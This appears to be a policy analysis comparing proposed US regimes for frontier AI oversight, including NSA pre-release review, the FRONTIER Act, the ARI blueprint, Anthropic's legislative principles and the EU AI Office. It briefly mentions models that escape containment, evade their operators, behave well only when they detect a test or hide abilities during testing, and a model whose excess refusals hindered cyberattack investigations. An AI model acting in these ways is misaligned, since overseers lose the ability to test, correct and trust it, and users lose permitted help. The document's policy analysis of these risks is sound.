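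Under antitrust law, an agreement among competitors on how to test models is much easier to defend than one on when to release them. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements in favour of the same policy don't by themselves prove an agreement, so the suit may well fail. A standards body that coordinated a slowdown, as Hassabis suggests it could, would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case.

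Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival labs could have certain conversations about safety. Bessent answered that labs should get no exemption from liability, but that is a different request, because a liability exemption would protect labs from claims by people their models harm. Congress could grant the waiver without exempting labs from liability, and could limit the waiver to talks about tests and incidents, with a government official present.

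### A voluntary body or a regulator

The private authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be a voluntary standards body. Its founders could leave, their rivals could ignore it, and no public agency could correct it. Bessent's plan would have added government supervision, but an executive order alone could not have made the body a regulator like FINRA, because a president can't require companies to join a private body without authority from Congress.

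Hassabis's full plan would create a binding regulator in practice, since a developer whose model failed the tests would lose the American market. Only the legal form would be unusual, because a private body would do the testing and a public agency would back its orders. The plan is a stage between voluntary testing and regulation only if something causes its mandatory stage to take effect.

FINRA's predecessor registered with the SEC in 1939, but Congress didn't make membership compulsory until 1983. A statute could set a much shorter timetable for AI, for example by requiring a public agency to decide within 18 months whether the tests are ready to become mandatory for developers, and to publish its reasons if they aren't.

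## Mandatory review by the National Security Agency: the American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) for testing before release. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It already has the secrets that a private standards body would depend on the government to share.

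Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. When Trump signed the June executive order, Gottheimer's office complained in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order's purely voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". He and Lawler announced their bill on September 18 and introduced it on November 10.

### How a review would work

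The bill applies to "covered foundation models". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can build other products on. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, and the NSA would carry out the reviews. MeriTalk's account mentions no computing threshold or test score for deciding which models are covered, so the bill's scope may depend heavily on the regulations Commerce writes.

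A model would go through these steps:

1. The developer gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. It must do this before the first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version.
2. The NSA has 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation* describes its access as "full".
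3. The NSA can extend the review once, by another 30 days.
4. The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before it deploys the model.
5. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

Developers must generally obey the NSA's recommendations, so a recommendation could amount to a veto. This would happen if the NSA told a company to make its model much worse at writing exploits and the company couldn't do that without ruining the model as a programming tool.

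The NSA would need enough staff to meet the deadline. Suppose five developers each submit a new or substantially modified model every two months, which makes 30 reviews a year. If each review takes 30 days, the NSA will have two or three under way at once, and if each takes 60 days, about five. Without enough staff, it would have to rush reviews or let models out unexamined. A broad definition of "substantial modification" would add to the queue, while a narrow one would encourage the kind of relabelling that Boeing used for MCAS.

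MeriTalk mentions no fine for skipping the review and no special appeal against the NSA's recommendations. A developer could probably still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows challenges to most final decisions by federal agencies, but most of the evidence in an NSA review could be classified, and the developer might not be allowed to see it. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), the president had ordered a company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. A federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, but not the classified evidence.

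A rival Senate bill, Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, does set a penalty. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. PolicyRisk reports a fine of at least $100,000 for each day a model stays available in breach of the rules. That minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, so a fine would have to be well above it to deter a leading developer.

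Neither bill is close to becoming law. The American AI Security Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes before then.

### Why an intelligence agency

Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the capacity, as well as the clearances, to replace a government review. He told CBS News (*N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*) that the government should test new models and say "'This is OK' or 'Make these changes'" before release.

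The NSA's best qualification is its knowledge of attackers. Because it spies on foreign hackers, it can compare what a model does with what those hackers can already do. A model adds little danger if it reproduces a technique a foreign military has used for years, but a lot if it automates a step the military still finds difficult. A private tester would struggle to tell these two cases apart.

The NSA also knows of unpublished software flaws, which would make an excellent test because a model can't have memorised the answers from its training data. But if the NSA ran the test on the developer's servers, the logs could reveal the flaws, so it would need a copy of the model on its own classified computers.

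Those computers are probably much harder to break into than a standards office's, but the NSA has suffered serious thefts. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the agency.

The argument about clearances is weaker. The government routinely clears employees of private contractors and could clear AI evaluators too, though this can take months. Classified knowledge is also a better reason to have the NSA test models than to make its conclusions binding on developers.

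### Secrecy and accountability

Much of what the NSA found would be classified, and the congressional committees that oversee the agency do most of their oversight in closed session. A developer might not be allowed to tell customers what it had changed or why. In an August letter, five senators warned that a "black-box" government process could drive companies and governments towards Chinese or other foreign models (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also worried that developers were overcorrecting, and described a model whose refusals hindered investigations of cyberattacks.

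The letter was about the administration's informal restrictions, not this bill. A law with fixed deadlines would make sudden shutdowns less likely, but customers still wouldn't know why the NSA had cleared one model and demanded changes to another.

The NSA's place in the Defense Department is a particular problem for Anthropic, which is in court with the department over its exclusion from military work. Under the bill, an agency that answers to Hegseth would decide what Anthropic must change in its next model. Even a fair review would look suspicious if outsiders could not read it. The NSA's director also has little protection from the White House. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh from the post in April 2025 without a public explanation.

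### Defending systems and exploiting their flaws

The NSA protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, which often run the same software. When it discovers a flaw in Windows, it can tell Microsoft, which will fix it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy.

The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. Other agencies have five working days to claim an interest, and their experts then try to agree on whether to disclose it. If they can't, a board from ten departments and agencies decides by majority vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board considers how widely people use the software, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely an adversary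 is to find it and how valuable it is for intelligence. Some flaws never reach the board, including those covered by agreements with foreign partners.

The rules favour disclosure in most cases. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that had been through the process before, but the number it withheld is secret.

EternalBlue shows the harm that can result when the NSA keeps a software flaw secret. The NSA used this method of breaking into Windows for more than five years, according to former officials who spoke to the Washington Post. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, after the NSA learned that the tool had been stolen and warned the company. The Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. Many computers were still vulnerable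 because their owners hadn't installed the fix. The agency did much better in January 2020, when it reported a serious flaw in Windows encryption to Microsoft and publicly took credit for finding it.

AI reviews would make the conflict worse. To test a model's hacking ability, the NSA would have it search widely used software for new flaws, and a strong model might find hundreds in a month. The agency would know about these flaws before the companies that could fix them, and a process that disclosed 39 flaws in a year could easily fall behind.

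The same abilities weaken the argument for keeping flaws secret. Researchers at RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover and publish only about 6% of a stock of secret flaws each year. But if a commercial model can find a flaw in an afternoon, other people with similar models will probably find it soon, and the NSA would gain less by keeping it secret.

The NSA would also have a conflict of interest over the models themselves. If it found a jailbreak in an American model that a foreign ministry uses, it could lose a source of intelligence by telling the developer. An unusually capable hacking model would also be useful to the NSA, which might use it while recommending that nobody else do so. I know of no evidence that the agency would abuse a review in this way, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell if it did.

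### The random-number standard

The NSA has been accused of using the job of making systems safer to weaken them. Computers need unpredictable numbers to create encryption keys. In 2006 NIST approved a way of generating them called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which there is a rule for adding points. If the generator's secret state is *s*, it produces

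output = *x*(*sQ*), next state = *x*(*sP*)

where *x* means a point's first coordinate. It should be practically impossible to work out *s* from the output. But suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. That person can use the output to recover the point *sQ*, multiply it by *e*, and get

*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*

The first coordinate of *sP* is the next state, which lets the person predict every later number. The real generator drops 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try.

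Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. The standard's points came from the NSA, and nobody outside the agency could tell whether it had kept *e*. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm the suspicion. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make it the default in a popular product, though RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

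Intruders also exploited the design by breaking into the code of Juniper, which makes network equipment, and replacing *Q* in its firewalls with a point of their own. This could have let them read traffic that customers thought was private.

The damage to trust lasted. In 2018 an international standards committee refused to adopt two NSA ciphers for small devices, though nobody had found a practical way to break them. Delegates from several allied countries had opposed them, partly because of Dual_EC_DRBG. Foreign customers could react similarly to an American AI model if the NSA had examined it for a month and secretly asked its developer to change it.

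The comparison isn't exact, because an AI developer would make the changes itself and so would have a better chance of noticing a back door than engineers who received two unexplained points. But some changes have both innocent and worrying uses. For example, the NSA might recommend storing what users type for longer, which would help catch hackers but also be useful for surveillance.

### A civilian decision with classified advice

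Separating testing from approval is one way to use the NSA's knowledge without giving it the decision. A classified unit, staffed partly by the NSA, would test the model and report to a civilian official. The official would decide what the developer must do, publish as much of the reasoning as possible, and defend it in court.

The government already handles foreign purchases of American companies somewhat like this. The Treasury-led Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States gets a threat assessment from the director of national intelligence, who has no vote. Britain's AI Security Institute also works closely with intelligence staff but is part of a civilian department.

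American bills have used civilian decision-makers too. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a now-defunct Senate bill, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to evaluate national-security risks (AGORA, 2024). Anthropic's draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would go to a judge, would also bar every other department from suspending a model's development or use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

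I think this is a better arrangement than the Gottheimer bill's, and a fairly small amendment could require developers to carry out only the recommendations that a civilian official had adopted. But NIST, a civilian agency, approved the Dual_EC_DRBG standard largely on the NSA's advice. A civilian official who can't assess a classified finding will tend to accept it, so the official's office would need its own experts with security clearances.

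Civilian approval also wouldn't control what the NSA does with the models and flaws it sees. Congress could bar the agency from using a submitted model for anything except the review, and require it to report any flaws it finds to the software's makers within a fixed time. Warner's bill would modernise how the government identifies and discloses AI-related flaws, according to Capitol Releases, which would address part of this problem.

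### Biological risks and loss of control

The NSA is much better prepared to test for hacking than for the other dangers. A hacking test can have a clear result, because the model either breaks into the target or doesn't. Testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen requires virologists, and sometimes trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work. Such trials can last longer than the 30-day review.

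Other parts of the government know more about this. The Energy Department's national laboratories have biologists, nuclear weapons designers, supercomputers and staff with security clearances. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put mandatory testing in that department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Gottheimer himself has proposed a narrower job for the NSA, one that fits its experience well. His 2025 bill would have the agency write a guide to protecting American AI from foreign adversaries, according to his office's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). The guide would cover threats such as disloyal employees and the theft of model weights, and the NSA would have to work with the national laboratories, CAISI and developers, according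 to SC Media.

MeriTalk doesn't list loss of control among the dangers the NSA would review. Gottheimer and Lawler address it in a separate bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would develop national standards for controlling AI agents. If Congress passed only the American AI Security Act, the NSA could clear a model that was good at evading its operators, as long as it gave attackers little help. The NSA hunts for intruders who hide in networks and disable monitoring, and that experience would help somewhat in testing models for evasion. It has much less experience with how training might lead a model to behave well only when it detects a test.

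CAISI could bring these specialists together without making any of them the regulator. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce on national-security testing that included the NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health.

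## A civilian regulator: the FRONTIER Act, the ARI blueprint and Anthropic's proposals

The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department oversee frontier developers, but would not require the department's approval before a model's release. The department would set minimum standards for how the largest companies manage catastrophic risks, license private organisations to check those companies, and issue an emergency order if a disaster seemed close. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the House sent the bill to two committees that day.

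### What the FRONTIER Act requires

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

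| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every quarter |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the precautions are good enough |

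A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone make a weapon, acted without human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime, or escaped control. But a developer must report any theft of model weights or loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably have had to be reported, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

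The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the minimum standards for safety frameworks. The under secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let someone train an equally dangerous model with half the computing, only Congress could extend the law to it.

The bill's licensed private checkers, called independent verification organisations, would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the checker would have another seven to say whether that is enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the checker would have to compare two quantities that nobody can measure well.

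A company that refuses to hire a checker, or denies it access, could be fined up to $1 million a day. There is no explicit fine for rejecting a recommendation, although the under secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action".

The checker has a reason to be strict even though the company chooses it. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But victims of a disaster could sue the checker only if they had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, so a careless checker might lose only future business.

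The bill would also stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one still in training or in use only inside the company. An order would work like this:

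1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The developer can see the evidence, and the Secretary has to justify the order.
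3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington.

The order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models that learned substantially from its outputs. Anyone who wilfully defied the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Courts could not review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended before a judge considered the evidence. Anthropic would at least have received the reasons in writing. A final order would also have to include a technical assessment if the department had published a relevant test method. That would give expert findings more formal weight than they had in June, but the Secretary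 could still overrule the under secretary.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not send another "is informed" letter on that ground. It could try citing another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army, and a court would then have to decide whether that was its real reason.

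### The ARI blueprint

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan under which the government would do much more of the checking itself. The plan uses the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act but covers only developers that also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI expects only a handful to qualify. Their safety frameworks would have to address large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research, as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control.

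The regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle. If one developer showed that a stronger precaution was practical, the regulator could require it of everyone. The regulator could change the technical details but never reduce the margin of safety. This addresses ARI's complaint that companies abandon their own promises. But the standards could also tighten without limit, as the radiation rule did, because the blueprint doesn't specify how much a given improvement in safety is worth. A rich developer could raise its rivals' costs by adopting a very expensive precaution.

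Examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and judge whether the framework is good enough. Government staff would do both at first. Private organisations might later take over much of the checking, but they would never judge the frameworks. The FRONTIER Act has a private organisation judge frameworks from the start. ARI says no healthy market for such organisations exists today and one may never emerge. It also opposes giving them immunity for negligence once the public depends on their work.

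Developers would file confidential reports every quarter on how far AI had taken over their research, and within four business days of a major change. Suppose AI systems working alone used 20% of a company's research computing in one quarter and 60% in the next, while the share of their work that people checked fell from 30% to 5%. The regulator would learn, before the company released anything, that human oversight was weakening. ARI wants these filings because automated research could create new dangers faster than the regulator updates its standards. The filings would also provide evidence, which companies now have reasons to keep private, of whether progress speeds up or stalls when AI improves AI.

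ARI's emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force while the court decided, up to a fixed limit. This seems better than the FRONTIER Act's procedure, because the government could act just as quickly and would have to defend its evidence within days. The drawback is that a judge would have to settle a difficult technical question in a hurry.

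Under the ARI blueprint, development or deployment should also stop while the company and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Examiners could start such a dispute by raising an objection, which would give them something close to a veto.

The whole regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The deadline would force Congress to check whether the regulator works, but opponents could then abolish it by blocking the renewal vote. Nine years is also a very long time in AI. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017.

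### Supervising a company or approving its models

ARI compares its examiners to the Federal Reserve staff who supervise the largest American banks. These staff check whether a bank has sensible rules for lending, whether it follows them, and whether it could survive if many loans went bad, but they don't approve each loan. An AI supervisor would similarly ask who at the company can stop a release, which test results would make that person stop it, and whether anyone has overruled them.

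Supervising developers takes fewer reviews than approving every model. Five very large developers would need at least ten reports a year under the FRONTIER Act, against perhaps 30 reviews under the NSA bill. A supervisor can also examine models that a company uses only internally, and a small update doesn't need a fresh approval.

The weakness is that a company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model. The FAA and Boeing followed the established process for the 737 MAX, and the plane was still unsafe. Supervisors can also find problems and fail to get them fixed. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks.

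ARI would therefore have government teams test models in addition to examining companies. Testing can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company has done nothing, whereas examinations can reveal that the company never ran the test. The FRONTIER Act relies more on process. It lets a developer publish its risk report on the day it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object before release.

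Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, think regulating models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. According to Common Dreams, they fear companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the same problem would weaken supervision, because a company's danger thresholds depend on tests for those dangers. It would weaken supervision a little less than case-by-case regulation, since protecting the weights and keeping good logs help whatever the model can do.

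### Anthropic's framework, draft bill and five principles

Anthropic's position has changed during 2026. In June it published a framework for testing frontier models alongside Amodei's essay. TRT Haber's *Anthropic Üst Yöneticisi Amodei'den yapay zeka için bağlayıcı düzenleme çağrısı* reports that the blocking power Amodei wanted would also cover withdrawing models already in use. The company then turned the framework into a draft bill for a few congressional offices, and the draft leaked in October.

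Anthropic's draft bill was the closest rival to the FRONTIER Act that autumn. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes it as a version of the FRONTIER Act with some provisions strengthened and others weakened, and weaker overall. The Commerce Department would need a judge's order to stop a model, but developers would have to report any model that broke out of containment and got into outside systems.

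On November 30 Amodei went well beyond the draft. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks of models they are training or using internally, as well as those they sell.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
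4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. The government could block the training or deployment of a model that passed set thresholds of ability, unless the company's safeguards had improved to match.

The fourth principle is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and a qualified agency could extend it. If a company needed its newest model's help to build the next, a 60-day wait would limit it to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four, even if research and training took no time. People would have time to study each model before it helped build the next one. The limit is looser in practice, because older models can continue research during the wait. A company might also avoid the limit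 by improving its models in many steps, each too small to count as "much stronger".

The fifth principle would give the government the most power, because the government could block a model before it was built. Someone would have to decide how much safeguards must improve for a given gain in ability, and there is no agreed scale for measuring either.

### What Anthropic does voluntarily

Anthropic has started on several of these measures without a law. Six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic has also begun assessing the risks of internal training and use. After releasing several frontier models this autumn, it has paused the general release of new ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic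 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic's most expensive step is probably delaying its next model. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It plans to use the six weeks to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work.

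METR estimated that Anthropic is now improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year ago. But much of the acceleration seems to come from AI speeding up its own development, which Amodei wants to slow.

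Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research on future models, but exempts safety research. The law Amodei wants would require a wait four to six times as long. A 14-day wait would still permit 26 generations of models a year, so it gives people some time to examine a model but does little to limit the pace of development.

Anthropic also judges its own progress. It will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied in January, but no regulator can require it to. Since November 19 it has also had public shareholders, who may be less patient if a rival takes its customers. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei himself argues that voluntary promises can't be enough, because one company that breaks them can endanger everyone.

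### Whether the rules would suit Anthropic

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, made the argument at more length, Freedom Bunker reports. He thinks rules for companies that can afford large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off.

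The rules would mostly not apply to small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a "handful of companies". A developer that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor. The objection is more serious for a company just behind the leaders, which might have to meet standards based on what Anthropic already does.

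Some of Amodei's proposals would hurt Anthropic. Complying with the new law would not protect the company from lawsuits, and states could set stricter rules in most areas. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors would have little reason to propose either.

The October draft fits the accusation better. It would have overridden some state laws and made it harder for Commerce to block a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI points out that it is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported and that it contained little of what Amodei's essay describes. He predicts the company will oppose strong bills in practice.

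Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to criticism of the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints. He said that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to turn into legal language and that the company took its damage threshold from California law. He defended the role of the courts as a guard against abuse of a substantial power, and promised to revise the section on state laws. Bullock proposes a good test of whether the company is sincere, which is to write the bill the November essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

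### Whether they are too weak

Mowshowitz rejects Cimino's comparison with workplace safety, where officials ask a judge to stop an imminent danger. He thinks the government should take a frontier model down first and argue afterwards, because a mistake could be permanent. He also worries that the government's only source of information inside a company could be an evaluator the company chose.

Mowshowitz likes the November principles more but doubts they would force companies to do much. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals very little. He says Anthropic already writes one safety document for California's law and another that it actually uses. He adds that embedded evaluators aren't getting everything an employee would see, because the companies are protecting trade secrets.

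Representative Greg Casar wants a ban instead, and introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Senator Bernie Sanders in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI has a narrower objection. He says Amodei's waiting periods are too short and would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically.

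Amodei answers that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain that last belief, and asks whether he would support a pause that every country joined. The question is fair because only the first reason depends on what other countries do.

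The concern about China also limits how long a wait the United States could accept. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of that lead, and a wait for every generation could use up the rest unless Chinese developers slowed down too. This is partly why he also asks Congress to include three chip-export bills in the annual defence bill: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

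### Prospects in Congress

Like the American AI Security Act, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for a bill that addresses public fears about AI.

Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats will almost certainly need some Republican votes. The FRONTIER Act's equal number of sponsors from each party should help. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Cimino says some members are very reluctant to pass any AI bill that doesn't also limit regulation. Many Republicans may insist on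 overriding state laws in return for their votes, and Democrats have less reason to agree now that they are about to hold the majority.

President Trump could veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. But he has accepted some guardrails in principle, so a narrow bill about weapons and hacking might have a better chance than Amodei's full list of proposals.

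Supporters could attach a regulator to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Trump would then have to veto the whole bill to stop it. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. This route can still fail, as it did in 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The defence bill would suit an NSA reviewer better than a Commerce Department one, because the committees that write it deal with the military.

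Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December. If the FRONTIER Act became law as part of that bill in December 2027, the under secretary's rules would be due in mid-2028 and the companies' safety frameworks at the end of that year. The largest developers might not need a licensed checker until mid-2029, though the Secretary's emergency power has no such delay.

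## Which models the regulator would cover and what it could order

American proposals differ widely in how they determine which models to cover. The FRONTIER Act uses the amount of computing that went into training, the June executive order uses a secret hacking test, and other bills use a company's spending or revenue. A model could easily be covered under one of these rules but not the others.

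### Four ways to decide which models count

| Test | Example | How a developer could avoid it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations (FRONTIER Act) | Train a small model on a large one's answers | Better algorithms need less computing |
| Measured ability | Classified hacking test (June order) | Hide the ability during the test | Models outgrow the test |
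| Spending or revenue | $500 million a year (AI Kill Switch Act) | Put off selling the model | Prices change |
| Designation | NSA director's decision (June order) | Lobby the official | The official stops paying attention |

Training compute is the easiest of these to apply. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the company's chips and electricity bills. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below a threshold that only Congress could lower. Models also improve after training when developers let them spend longer on each answer, and a count of training operations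 doesn't reflect that improvement.

Measuring compute in dollars makes this worse. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A dollar then buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the threshold is 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the price per operation halves, the threshold rises to 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations, while better algorithms are reducing the computing that a dangerous model needs.

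The same bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. This exempts small firms, but also any new laboratory that has spent billions and sold nothing. The lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it has no revenue test.

A test of ability comes closest to measuring what the regulator cares about. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* notes that cheap open-weight models and small specialised ones fall below the June order's threshold for now. If small models become good at hacking, a test of ability would catch them, while a compute threshold would miss them. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it, and if the threshold is secret, a company can't tell whether its model is covered. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government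 Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She thinks AI review could work the same way.

Designation is the most flexible method and the easiest to abuse. An official can add a dangerous model that falls below every numerical threshold, but can also exempt a friend's model or single out a critic's.

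A sensible law would use these tests in sequence. Developers above a compute or spending threshold would have to submit a model for a short test of ability, and the result would determine which models get a full review. Officials could add a model from below the threshold if they published reasons that a court could check.

### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Act already takes a similar approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users, and can update the threshold without a new law.

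Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The risks include weapons, hacking and loss of control, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Most of the American proposals cover a narrower range of risks.

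These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrections, have the model withdrawn, and fine the developer. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the office can evaluate models before release. Developers do not need a licence from the office to release a model.

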